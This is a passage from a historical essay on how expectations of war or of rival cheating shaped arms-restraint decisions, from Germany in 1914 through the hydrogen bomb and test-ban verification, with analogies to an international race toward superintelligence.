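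Jarausch describes what followed as a calculated risk. Bethmann backed an Austrian attack on Serbia, hoping that Russia would stay out and that the crisis would split Germany's opponents. The generals had promised him a good chance of winning if Russia and France did fight. He thought a world war with Britain on the other side was unacceptable.

In 1918 Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He attributed this to the constant threat of attack, the growing likelihood that war would become inevitable, and the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being beaten, but not in two years' time. He was defending his record by then, and historians have questioned whether Riezler later reworked the July entries in his diary. But two general staff studies, on Russia's railways and its growing power, reached the foreign office just before the decision to back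 Austria, which supports the account of what worried him. In July Bethmann seems to have been more fatalistic about Russia's growth than about war, which he did not think was certain.

Moltke used stronger language in his memorandum to Bethmann of 29 July (*The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). He described a sequence in which every move forced the next. Austria could not fight Serbia without also mobilising against Russia. A clash between Austria and Russia would then be inevitable, Germany would have to mobilise to save its ally, and France would join Russia. He expected the war to ruin European civilisation for decades and thought only a miracle could prevent it. Even so, he advised finding out quickly whether Russia and France would fight, because Germany's position was getting worse every day.

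This sequence depended on earlier German choices, though Moltke presented it almost as a law of nature. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so once Russia began to mobilise against Germany, every day of talks left less time to do so. Germany could have kept a plan to defend on both fronts, as Moltke's uncle had done when he held the same post. A few more days of diplomacy would then have done much less harm to its military position.

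### Proposals for limits, and why they failed

Governments that refused limits on arms mostly did not cite the inevitability of war as a reason, which suggests that belief in inevitable war was not the main obstacle to restraint.

In 1899, Russia's Tsar Nicholas II called a peace conference at The Hague, where his delegates proposed a five-year freeze on the size of the powers' armies. The German military delegate replied that the cost of the army was not a heavy burden on Germans, and that counting soldiers would leave out other parts of military strength, such as railways, fortresses and length of service. Other delegates also had doubts, and the conference declared only that limits would be desirable. Germany refused because it was confident. The freeze would have applied to the Russian army, whose growth alarmed Moltke and Bethmann fifteen years later, although it would not have stopped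 Russia from building railways.

Britain wanted to discuss arms limits at the second Hague conference in 1907. Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor, announced that Germany would not take part in the discussion, saying he knew of no formula that would suit countries in such different positions. The conference recommended further study. Bülow's objection resembles the third claim behind "if we pause, they will not", that no agreement can hold. But it also suited Germany, which was building a fleet to challenge Britain's.

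The most serious attempt came in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. The British wanted Germany to drop or slow a planned expansion of its fleet, and the Germans wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany became involved in a continental war. Britain would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because a broader pledge might have left France to face Germany alone. Tirpitz did not want to give up ships, and the Kaiser sided with him. Bethmann offered to resign over this dispute.

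In the Haldane talks, the prospect of war did obstruct a deal, because a promise of neutrality matters only if war is possible. But neither side needed to think war was certain for this to happen. Bethmann, who was gloomier than most about Germany's position, was also the German leader who most wanted an agreement with Britain. In 1918 he still believed that only a rapprochement with Britain could have prevented the war. His pessimism made him keener on limits because he thought they could still change the outcome.

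A month after Haldane's visit, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, suggested a "naval holiday" in which Britain would build no new battleships for a year if Germany did the same. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. When Churchill repeated the offer in 1913, German officials objected that idle shipyards would lay off workers and that other navies would go on building. Many people in Britain were sceptical too. Of the German objections, the Kaiser's is the closest to fatalism, because he treated hostility as a fixed reason why rivals cannot make a bargain. His reasoning would also rule out nearly all arms control, which is useful mainly between countries that are not allies.

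Meanwhile the Anglo-German naval race was easing without a treaty. Trachtenberg observes that by 1914 Russia had replaced Britain as Germany's main enemy, and that the German government had shifted its attention from the navy to the army. The expectation of a land war increased spending on the army and left less money for battleships. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of sixteen British battleships to ten German ones, close to what Churchill had in mind. Someone who looked only at the naval race in 1913 might have concluded that the danger of war was receding.

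### Who else expected war

Similar talk of inevitable war was common among Germany's opponents. In early 1913, the British ambassador in Paris reported that many Frenchmen thought war was inevitable within two years and might be better fought soon. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, favoured war at about that time because France and Russia were ready and Austria was in confusion. Trachtenberg uses this evidence to argue that Germany's preventive thinking does not show that Germany was mainly responsible for the war.

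He finds the Russian evidence harder to interpret. According to the prime minister's memoirs, published in 1935, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told him in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it early. But during the crisis of July 1914, Sukhomlinov took a hard line in official meetings while quietly making sure that the foreign minister knew how weak the army was. He may have talked about inevitable war because his colleagues and the nationalist press expected it of him. Officials who call war inevitable in cabinet meetings may therefore be reflecting the mood of the meeting more than their own beliefs.

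Trachtenberg's critics in Jervis and colleagues do not accept his comparison of France and Russia with Germany. Dale Copeland argues that France and Russia thought in July 1914 that war was inevitable within days because they correctly saw that Germany was bent on it, whereas German leaders wanted to fight before a decline that would take years. Stephen Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. If Copeland is right, French and Russian leaders who thought war inevitable were making a reasonable judgement about Germany, while German leaders were predicting a war that their own policy could still have prevented.

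Trachtenberg accepts that preventive-war logic "played an important role" in Berlin, but he disputes Fischer's further claim that Germany had planned a European war. For example, Fischer cited Jagow's letter of 18 July as evidence of a belief in a coming struggle between "Teuton and Slav", but Trachtenberg checked the original and found no such phrase. Jagow had written that Russia was not ready to fight and concluded that Austria's war with Serbia could remain local. Other historians, including Hew Strachan, deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war at all, which is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's own later admission.

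### Complacency

Some historians reject the view that Europe was resigned to war. Holger Afflerbach and Friedrich Kießling found that the idea of an "improbable war" was also common at the time, according to 1914-1918-online. Afflerbach and David Stevenson explored the question further in a collection of essays, *An Improbable War?* (2007). Riezler himself published a book in 1914 arguing that a war between the great alliances was unlikely because everyone feared its consequences.

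Investors do not seem to have expected war either. In London, the prices of the great powers' government bonds barely moved in the first three weeks after the murder at Sarajevo, and fell sharply only in the last days of July. Holders of those bonds stood to lose heavily from a long war, so they had good reason to sell early if they expected one. But bond prices cannot show what generals thought, and investors knew nothing of the assurances Germany had privately given Austria.

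The two common views can be reconciled, because someone can believe that a great war must come one day and also assume that it will not come this summer. On 5 July, when the Kaiser met his advisers to discuss Austria's request for support, one of his generals noted the prevailing opinion that Russia would not intervene. The Prussian war minister doubted that Austria would even act. The next day Bethmann promised that Germany would stand by Austria whatever it decided.

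Complacency probably did at least as much harm at this point as fatalism. Bethmann had urged Vienna to show moderation during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. He and the Kaiser would have had strong reasons to do so again if they had been certain in early July that Russia would fight and Britain would follow. The Kaiser did try to draw back late in the month, when he saw that a great war was close. But they would also have had less reason to gamble if they had thought that peace with Russia could last. They thought the gamble was safe because they were optimistic about Russia's reaction, and they could tolerate the risk of war because they feared Russia's future growth. Neither belief alone would probably have led to the same decision.

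The German case is therefore weaker evidence about arms restraint than people often assume. The belief that time was running out helped lead Germany to risk war in July 1914, but it did not clearly cause any of the earlier refusals to limit arms. Most of those came from confidence, domestic politics or what the other side demanded in return.

### Striking before a rival's superintelligence

In AI, the feared shift is much steeper than the one Germany faced, because superintelligence might give a rival lasting dominance. In the bargaining example, suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 60% to zero within a year. Even if the rival handed over everything for that year, the offer would be worth only 10, against 50 from attacking now. A government that believed it faced such a shift could be tempted to strike even if it had never thought war was inevitable.

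Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. For this last point, they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

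But they do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

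*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to keep the peace by using states' temptation to act before a rival pulls ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They would start with spying and covert interference, and could go as far as cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Since each state would know that its rivals could ruin such a project, none should gain by starting one. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

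The proposal is attractive because it does not require rivals to trust each other, and a state that believed it could stop a rival's project later would have less reason to race or attack today. However, analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could do enough damage, and strikes on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start the war the proposal is meant to prevent. States would also have to know when a rival had crossed the line. A government that misjudged its rival's progress might sabotage an ordinary commercial project or notice a dangerous one too late.

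Fatalism would make the scheme less stable. A threat of sabotage restrains a state only if that state expects to be left alone when it holds back. A government convinced that its rival will seek dominance sooner or later has no reason to wait for clear evidence before sabotaging it, particularly if it thinks its own ability to interfere is shrinking. The rival, seeing the preparations for sabotage, would have less reason to hold back. Moltke's argument about losing ground every day would apply to sabotage too, since a rival could use any delay to move its data centres underground or copy its systems elsewhere.

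Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials who do not take superintelligence seriously are less likely to attack a rival over it, so complacency may make war less likely, the opposite of its effect in July 1914. But these officials may also see little need for safeguards against losing control of their own systems. Warning them could therefore increase their support for restraint or their temptation to strike first, depending on whether they think a rival would accept limits.

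## Assuming the rival will build it anyway, as in the hydrogen bomb decision

A government can give up on restraint without expecting a war. It only has to believe that its rival will build some dangerous technology in any case. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The rival is able to build it.
2. The rival will build it whether or not we hold back.
3. We could not tolerate the rival having it while we did not.
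4. Holding back would therefore change nothing except to leave us behind, so we should build it too.

Scientists and spies can investigate whether the rival is able to build the technology. Whether the rival would go ahead even if we held back depends on how it responds to us, which is hard to learn without offering mutual restraint. How bad it would be to come second depends on what the technology can do and how fast the loser could catch up.

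Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a government has another option besides building the technology or renouncing it unconditionally. It could offer to hold back for as long as its rival did. American officials faced this choice in the winter of 1949–50, when they debated whether to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote down their reasons in secret before the decision, so their papers are unusually good evidence of what they believed.

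### The scientists' advice

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, three years earlier than American and British intelligence had expected. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which nobody yet knew how to make. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. Adding more fuel makes the explosion larger, with no known limit.

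The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine advisers met on the last weekend of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight would endorse such an effort. The same report asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, so the advisers were not against nuclear arms in general.

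Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They recognized that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that American work on it would not deter them. They added that if the Soviets ever used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb. They could accept that the rival might go ahead because they did not think coming second would be intolerable.

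The six also hoped to limit war "by example". McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, concluded in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Stalin to follow the example.

The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite all nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop the weapon. They thought this could work without inspectors, because no country could be sure of its design without a test, and other countries could very probably detect the test from a distance. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. In 1954 testimony reprinted in Polenberg's (2002) *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Fermi recalled wanting to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

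Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, describe this pledge as a middle way between a crash programme and total renunciation, but they think it left a gap. By making American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union had it. Yet they had also written that atomic bombs were an adequate means of retaliation.

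### The case for going ahead

In November, the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), reported to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the commissioners had split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Despite this split, all five accepted that the Russians could probably develop the bomb about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States could detect the first Russian test.

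A written exchange between Strauss and another commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, shows where they disagreed. According to Galison and Bernstein, Strauss wrote out three questions and Smyth answered on the same page. Smyth agreed that the bomb was within Soviet capabilities and that it was reasonable to assume the Russians might undertake it. To the third question, whether America could afford not to have such a weapon, he wrote "I don't know", and asked whether America could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible. Smyth opposed the bomb, so an official could take a Soviet effort seriously without wanting an American one. He also told Truman that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

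Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who favoured the bomb, wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly first about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed or seemed impossible in the near future. Dean wanted to make the offer even though he thought the prospect of agreement was "not good" and an aggressive Soviet war was a strong possibility.

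The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the US armed services, wrote that Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb without American possession "would be intolerable", and that "a unilateral decision" by the United States not to develop it would not prevent its development elsewhere. They did not discuss what a joint commitment not to develop it might do.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to President Truman dismissing the idea of relying on "a mere paper pledge". He argued that the Russians could make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the hydrogen bomb design then seemed to need, in small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. He conceded that the blast of a full test would be noticeable, but he saw little use in learning that Russia had nearly acquired the bomb if America was too far behind to catch up. He thought catastrophe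 was "all but certain" if Russia got it first.

McMahon agreed with the bomb's opponents that arms races lead to war. He wanted Truman to build the bomb, but also to give a speech at the United Nations that used the horror of it to press the Soviet Union to accept international control. Around the same time, according to Galison and Bernstein, he favoured an ultimatum warning that the United States might attack if the Soviets tried to develop the weapon. So the same belief that coming second was dangerous could support an arms race, a disarmament campaign or a preventive war.

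Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, objected on different grounds. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation, and he warned that if the United States later reversed it during a tense period, other governments might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. This is a serious difficulty for the view that a pause carries little risk because work can always restart.

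### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Acheson's staff agreed that the government had to assume the Russians were going ahead. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers recommended proceeding, in a meeting with Truman that lasted seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and, when everyone nodded, replied that in that case "we have no choice". Bundy took this story from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who had probably heard it from Acheson. An Oxford University Press blog post reports that Truman asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?"

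If Truman did ask whether the Soviets could build the bomb, the answer settled only the first premise. They might have been able to build it and still have accepted a mutual ban, or they might have built it first without gaining much from it. His advisers had written to him about both possibilities, but neither seems to have come up in those seven minutes.

Truman's order was narrower than its reputation suggests. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) promised to continue only until there was "a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy". The paper recommending that Truman order a wider review of strategy, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge later decisions.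 The programme largely did prejudge them. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, and according to Bundy neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

Bundy's main complaint is that nobody presented Truman with a middle option between unilateral renunciation and an unqualified decision to build. That is slightly too strong, because the Commission's memorandum had mentioned Fermi and Rabi's condition and the secret approach that Dean and Strauss wanted. But it gave each only a few lines, and Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to say more.

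Beliefs about the Soviet Union were only part of the reason. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could pressure him, and McMahon hinted at trouble in Congress if he decided against the hydrogen bomb. Because of secrecy, even George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. Oppenheimer told Kennan that any arms control plan looser than the existing American one would meet too much opposition within the government to win approval in time. The existing plan called for an elaborate international authority, and Moscow had rejected it repeatedly since 1946. Oppenheimer's fatalism about Washington, whatever he thought of Moscow, may help explain why nobody pushed the more modest idea of a pledge.

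### The proposal to postpone the first test

Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951, and the Commission planned to test a full-scale device in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. That April the State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the Second World War. In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the test, and Bush put the idea to Acheson in person.

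The panel hoped to use the delay to seek a ban on such tests. A test ban would have been much easier to check than a ban on research, because each side could detect the other's explosions without inspectors in its territory, using the methods that had revealed the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Both could go on with theoretical work, but neither could be confident that it had a weapon without carrying out a banned test, which the other would notice.

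The panel also thought an American test would make a Soviet bomb more likely, since it would prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible and give Moscow an urgent reason to match it. Debris from the test might also contain clues to the design. Hydrogen bombs might favour the Soviet Union, because America and its allies had more large cities to lose. The panel thought the American lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make a delay safe.

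Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor, had sat in on the panel's meeting of 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). He argued against the plan because he expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up and then break it with a test of their own. He doubted that monitoring from a distance would always work, and thought Moscow would never accept inspectors if that monitoring stopped working. He also hoped that a clear American lead might frighten the Soviets into disarming.

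Nitze's first point was stronger in 1952 than it would have been in 1949. When Fermi and Rabi wrote, neither side knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, so a ban would have stopped both at a similar stage. By 1952 the Americans had a device nearly ready and the Soviets did not, so the Americans would have given up their lead by accepting a ban.

The panel submitted its report around the beginning of September. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and the defense secretary, Robert Lovett, rejected the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal, though he would almost certainly have refused it. The test went ahead on 1 November. The explosion yielded 10.4 megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island on which the device had stood.

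### What the Soviet Union was doing

The Americans who expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb were right. In 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision, the physicist Igor Tamm formed a group in Moscow to work on one, and the young Andrei Sakharov joined it. The Soviets also had information from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked on the American bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, found that Soviet physicists and officials treated the hydrogen bomb as the next step after the atomic one, without a debate like the one in Washington. The Soviet government formally ordered its development on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which may have hurried the order.

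In August 1953, nine months after the United States tested a true hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955 it dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft.

The American belief that the Russians would build the hydrogen bomb was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because it was not false to begin with. The Soviet record shows that Moscow was going ahead without an offer of mutual restraint, but not how it would have responded to one.

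Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, from developing a hydrogen bomb. If the United States had abandoned or suspended its own work, he thought, they would have seen either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have exploited it. He had no obvious motive to defend the American decision to go ahead, since he later became a leading Soviet dissident and an advocate of arms control. He knew the Soviet project from the inside, but he was a junior scientist in 1949 and was reconstructing what Stalin would have thought. His judgement also counts more against Conant's hope of leading by example than against a ban that the Americans would have dropped as soon as they detected a Soviet test.

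### Whether the Americans missed a chance

Bundy believes the two governments may have missed a great opportunity, because nobody tried to get a ban. He was not neutral, since he had been the 1952 panel's executive secretary and was arguing in 1982 for a new ban on all nuclear tests. But his claim is modest, as he does not say that Stalin would have accepted a ban, and he thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he considered.

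It might have been worth trying even if Stalin would probably have refused. Let p be the chance that a rival accepts a ban and keeps it, B the benefit if it does, and c the cost of the delay if it does not. By the same reasoning as in the assurance game, the offer is worth making if

p > c/(B+c)

If a failed offer would do a twentieth as much harm as a successful one would do good, the offer is worth making whenever its chance of success is above about 5%. If the harm and good would be equal, the chance must be above 50%. Fermi and Rabi thought a failed offer would do little harm, because the United States could detect a test and retaliate with atomic bombs, while McMahon thought it would do enormous harm.

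The best evidence on this comes from Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he concluded that the advisers' opposition had been basically correct. Strauss had claimed that if the United States had waited for the first Soviet test, the Soviets would not have given it time to catch up. Bundy reports that York answered this by comparing the tests each side carried out. York found that even if the Americans had done nothing until August 1953, they could have kept roughly level with the Soviet programme and would have had far more atomic bombs in the meantime.

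The dates broadly support York. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to their full-scale test. At the same pace, an American programme begun in August 1953 would have reached a full-scale test in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb. Under a test ban the gap would probably have been smaller, because American scientists could have continued theoretical work. This assumes that the Soviet programme would have kept to the same timetable and that the American laboratories could have regained their momentum quickly. Nobody in 1949 could have known the Soviet dates, so York's calculation is better evidence that waiting would have been safe than that Truman should have known it.

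Bundy accepts York's technical case but disagrees about the politics, because a president who had renounced the bomb and then had to announce a Soviet one would have suffered terrible damage. Dean had worried that a renunciation would unsettle America's friends in Western Europe. Both harms would have been smaller if the Soviet Union had broken a public promise, because the president could then have blamed Moscow and resumed the work with more support.

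If Sakharov was right about Stalin, the likely benefit was smaller than Bundy's phrase "a great opportunity" suggests. Some chance of Soviet restraint remained, partly because leaders change. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the first Soviet test involving fusion. A ban that lasted only until then would have left the decision to his successors, one of whom agreed in 1963 to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. It is impossible to know whether they would have chosen differently from Stalin in 1953.

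The American belief that the Russians would build the bomb was well founded, but it did not justify not offering them mutual restraint. If the Russians had refused, the Americans would have lost a few weeks or months. If the Russians had accepted and then cheated, the Americans would probably have found out in time to respond.

The same case is harder to make for AI. The hydrogen bomb was unusually well suited to a conditional offer because its makers had to test it before they could rely on it, and the other side could detect the explosion. An AI developer can train and test a system inside a building, and a rival may learn of it only when someone uses it. If superintelligence also gave its first owner a lasting advantage, as McMahon feared of the hydrogen bomb, a few months' delay could be very damaging. But a company that paused would keep its chips, staff and existing models, and could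 probably restart faster than a weapons laboratory starting from theory. An American official who is sure that China will build superintelligence anyway therefore still has to show that the United States could not notice in time and catch up.

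## Expecting the rival to cheat, and what that does to verification

The hydrogen bomb ban that Fermi and Rabi proposed needed no inspectors, because a test would probably have revealed cheating. Most agreements are harder to check, and somebody usually has to invent and fund the means of detection years before there is a treaty to enforce. A government that expects its rival to cheat may see no point in funding that work, or it may spend far more on it than a trusting government would.

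### How suspicion changes the value of detection

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats unnoticed, the government loses 20. If the government catches the cheating early, it loses only 2, because it can restart its own programme. Refusing the treaty is worth 0, and monitoring would catch cheating nine times in ten.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Treaty without monitoring | Treaty with monitoring | What monitoring adds |
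|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 33% | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 50% | −5, so refuse | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 80% | −14, so refuse | −1, so refuse | 0 |

The treaty loses value as a government grows more suspicious of its rival, with or without monitoring. But monitoring adds little for a government that trusts its rival, more for one that is unsure, and nothing for one that is nearly certain its rival will cheat.

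These figures leave out deterrence: a rival that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat. If monitoring cut the chance of cheating from 80% to 20%, the monitored treaty would be worth 7.2, and even a very suspicious government should want it. A fatalist rules out deterrence, believing the rival will cheat however likely it is to be caught.

A government that believes no agreement could hold has no reason to fund research on monitoring. When somebody later proposes a treaty, its officials can truthfully reply that nobody knows how to verify one. If the research would have succeeded, the government's belief is part of the reason no agreement can hold.

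Fatalism should harm cooperative monitoring more than unilateral monitoring. The Oxford Martin School report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellites and spying, from cooperative ones, which need the other state's participation. A government that has given up on treaties still wants to know what its rival is building, so it should still pay for satellites, but it has much less reason to develop inspections that the rival would have to accept.

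### The experts in Geneva

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. Washington wanted a working control system before agreeing to a ban, whereas Moscow wanted the ban first. In 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the monitoring question before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a way to delay a ban, but he accepted.

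The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, though the CIA's Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, called it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

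The difficulty was telling underground tests from earthquakes. The experts estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The experts had measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons.

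The next day, Eisenhower was encouraged enough by their report to offer a one-year halt to testing, and all three countries stopped that autumn. But several of America's last tests before the halt were underground, and American seismologists concluded from them that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how they disagreed along national lines about almost everything, including whose seismographs were better.

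One dispute concerned how strong a tremor an explosion of a given size would cause. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, the two sides fitted different lines to the measurements:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was about small tests. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. Weaker earthquakes are much more common, so the Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets calculated 3,000. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000.

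American officials expected cheating and wanted a system that could catch a determined cheat, while Soviet officials wanted a ban with as few foreign inspectors as possible. Each delegation interpreted the data in a way that suited its government. The physicist Hans Bethe was a partial exception. He supported a test ban but defended a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, which was awkward for supporters of a treaty. Burr and Montford note that the American claim that the experts had seriously understated the difficulty of verification later proved wrong.

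### What the Vela programme bought

Suspicion also led the United States to fund better detection. On 2 September 1959, the Defense Department began a research programme called Vela to detect and identify foreign nuclear explosions. According to Sandia Lab News, no test ban treaty existed at the time.

The seismic part of Vela began at about $10 million a year and soon grew to about $66 million. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. Much of this paid for large arrays of seismometers and a standard network of recording stations around the world. Vela also developed satellites to watch for explosions in the atmosphere and in space, as DARPA's *Vela* describes, and the first pair went into orbit in October 1963.

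Vela's research affected policy before its satellites flew. In the summer of 1962 President Kennedy asked senior advisers to review the program's new seismic results, and over the following months the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded. Vela is therefore good evidence that expecting a rival to cheat can increase spending on verification.

Vela is weaker evidence that the officials who paid for it believed in a treaty. The Pentagon ran Vela while the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for more tests, and data on Soviet explosions were useful to American intelligence with or without a ban. However, Vela also funded research on how to conduct inspections inside another country, which was useful mainly if there was an agreement.

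### Three inspections or seven

The halt in testing lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed during a crisis over Berlin. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Talks on a permanent ban continued, by then mostly about how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on site each year.

American officials had usually asked for 20 inspections, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Kennedy's government came to think that eight to ten would deter cheating, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

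Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both seven and three as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Neither number came from a seismologist. A rough calculation suggests that the numbers mattered less than the quality of the instruments. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. The chance of visiting at least one secret test is then 14% with three inspections, 31% with seven and 68% with twenty. If better instruments explained 80 of the tremors, leaving 20 that still included the five tests, three inspections would have a 60% chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors.

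Better seismology could therefore have closed much of the gap without either side conceding. In a March 1963 report on the deadlock, the Harvard Crimson wrote that recent advances in detection made the American insistence on inspections seem unwarranted.

Some of the opposition in Washington to a test ban had little to do with verification. The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing in every environment could keep the United States ahead, which would have been a reason to reject even a ban that nobody could evade. Conservative senators had wanted an ironclad verification system since the Eisenhower administration, when Secretary of State Christian Herter thought an imperfect one would be enough to discourage cheating. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, also accepted that a ban carried some risk but thought the United States would be in more danger without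 one.

Khrushchev had a different reason to resist inspections. He told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured them wanted to bring spies into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he admitted that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear of exposing that weakness was reason enough to resist, whether or not he believed that war was inevitable or that the Americans would cheat.

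### Kennedy's speech and the limited treaty

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that many people thought peace was impossible. He called this "a dangerous, defeatist belief" because it led to the conclusion that war was inevitable. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes as well as Soviet ones. He also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not do so, and announced that the American, British and Soviet governments would soon hold talks in Moscow.

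Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Soviet newspapers published the text, and the authorities soon stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

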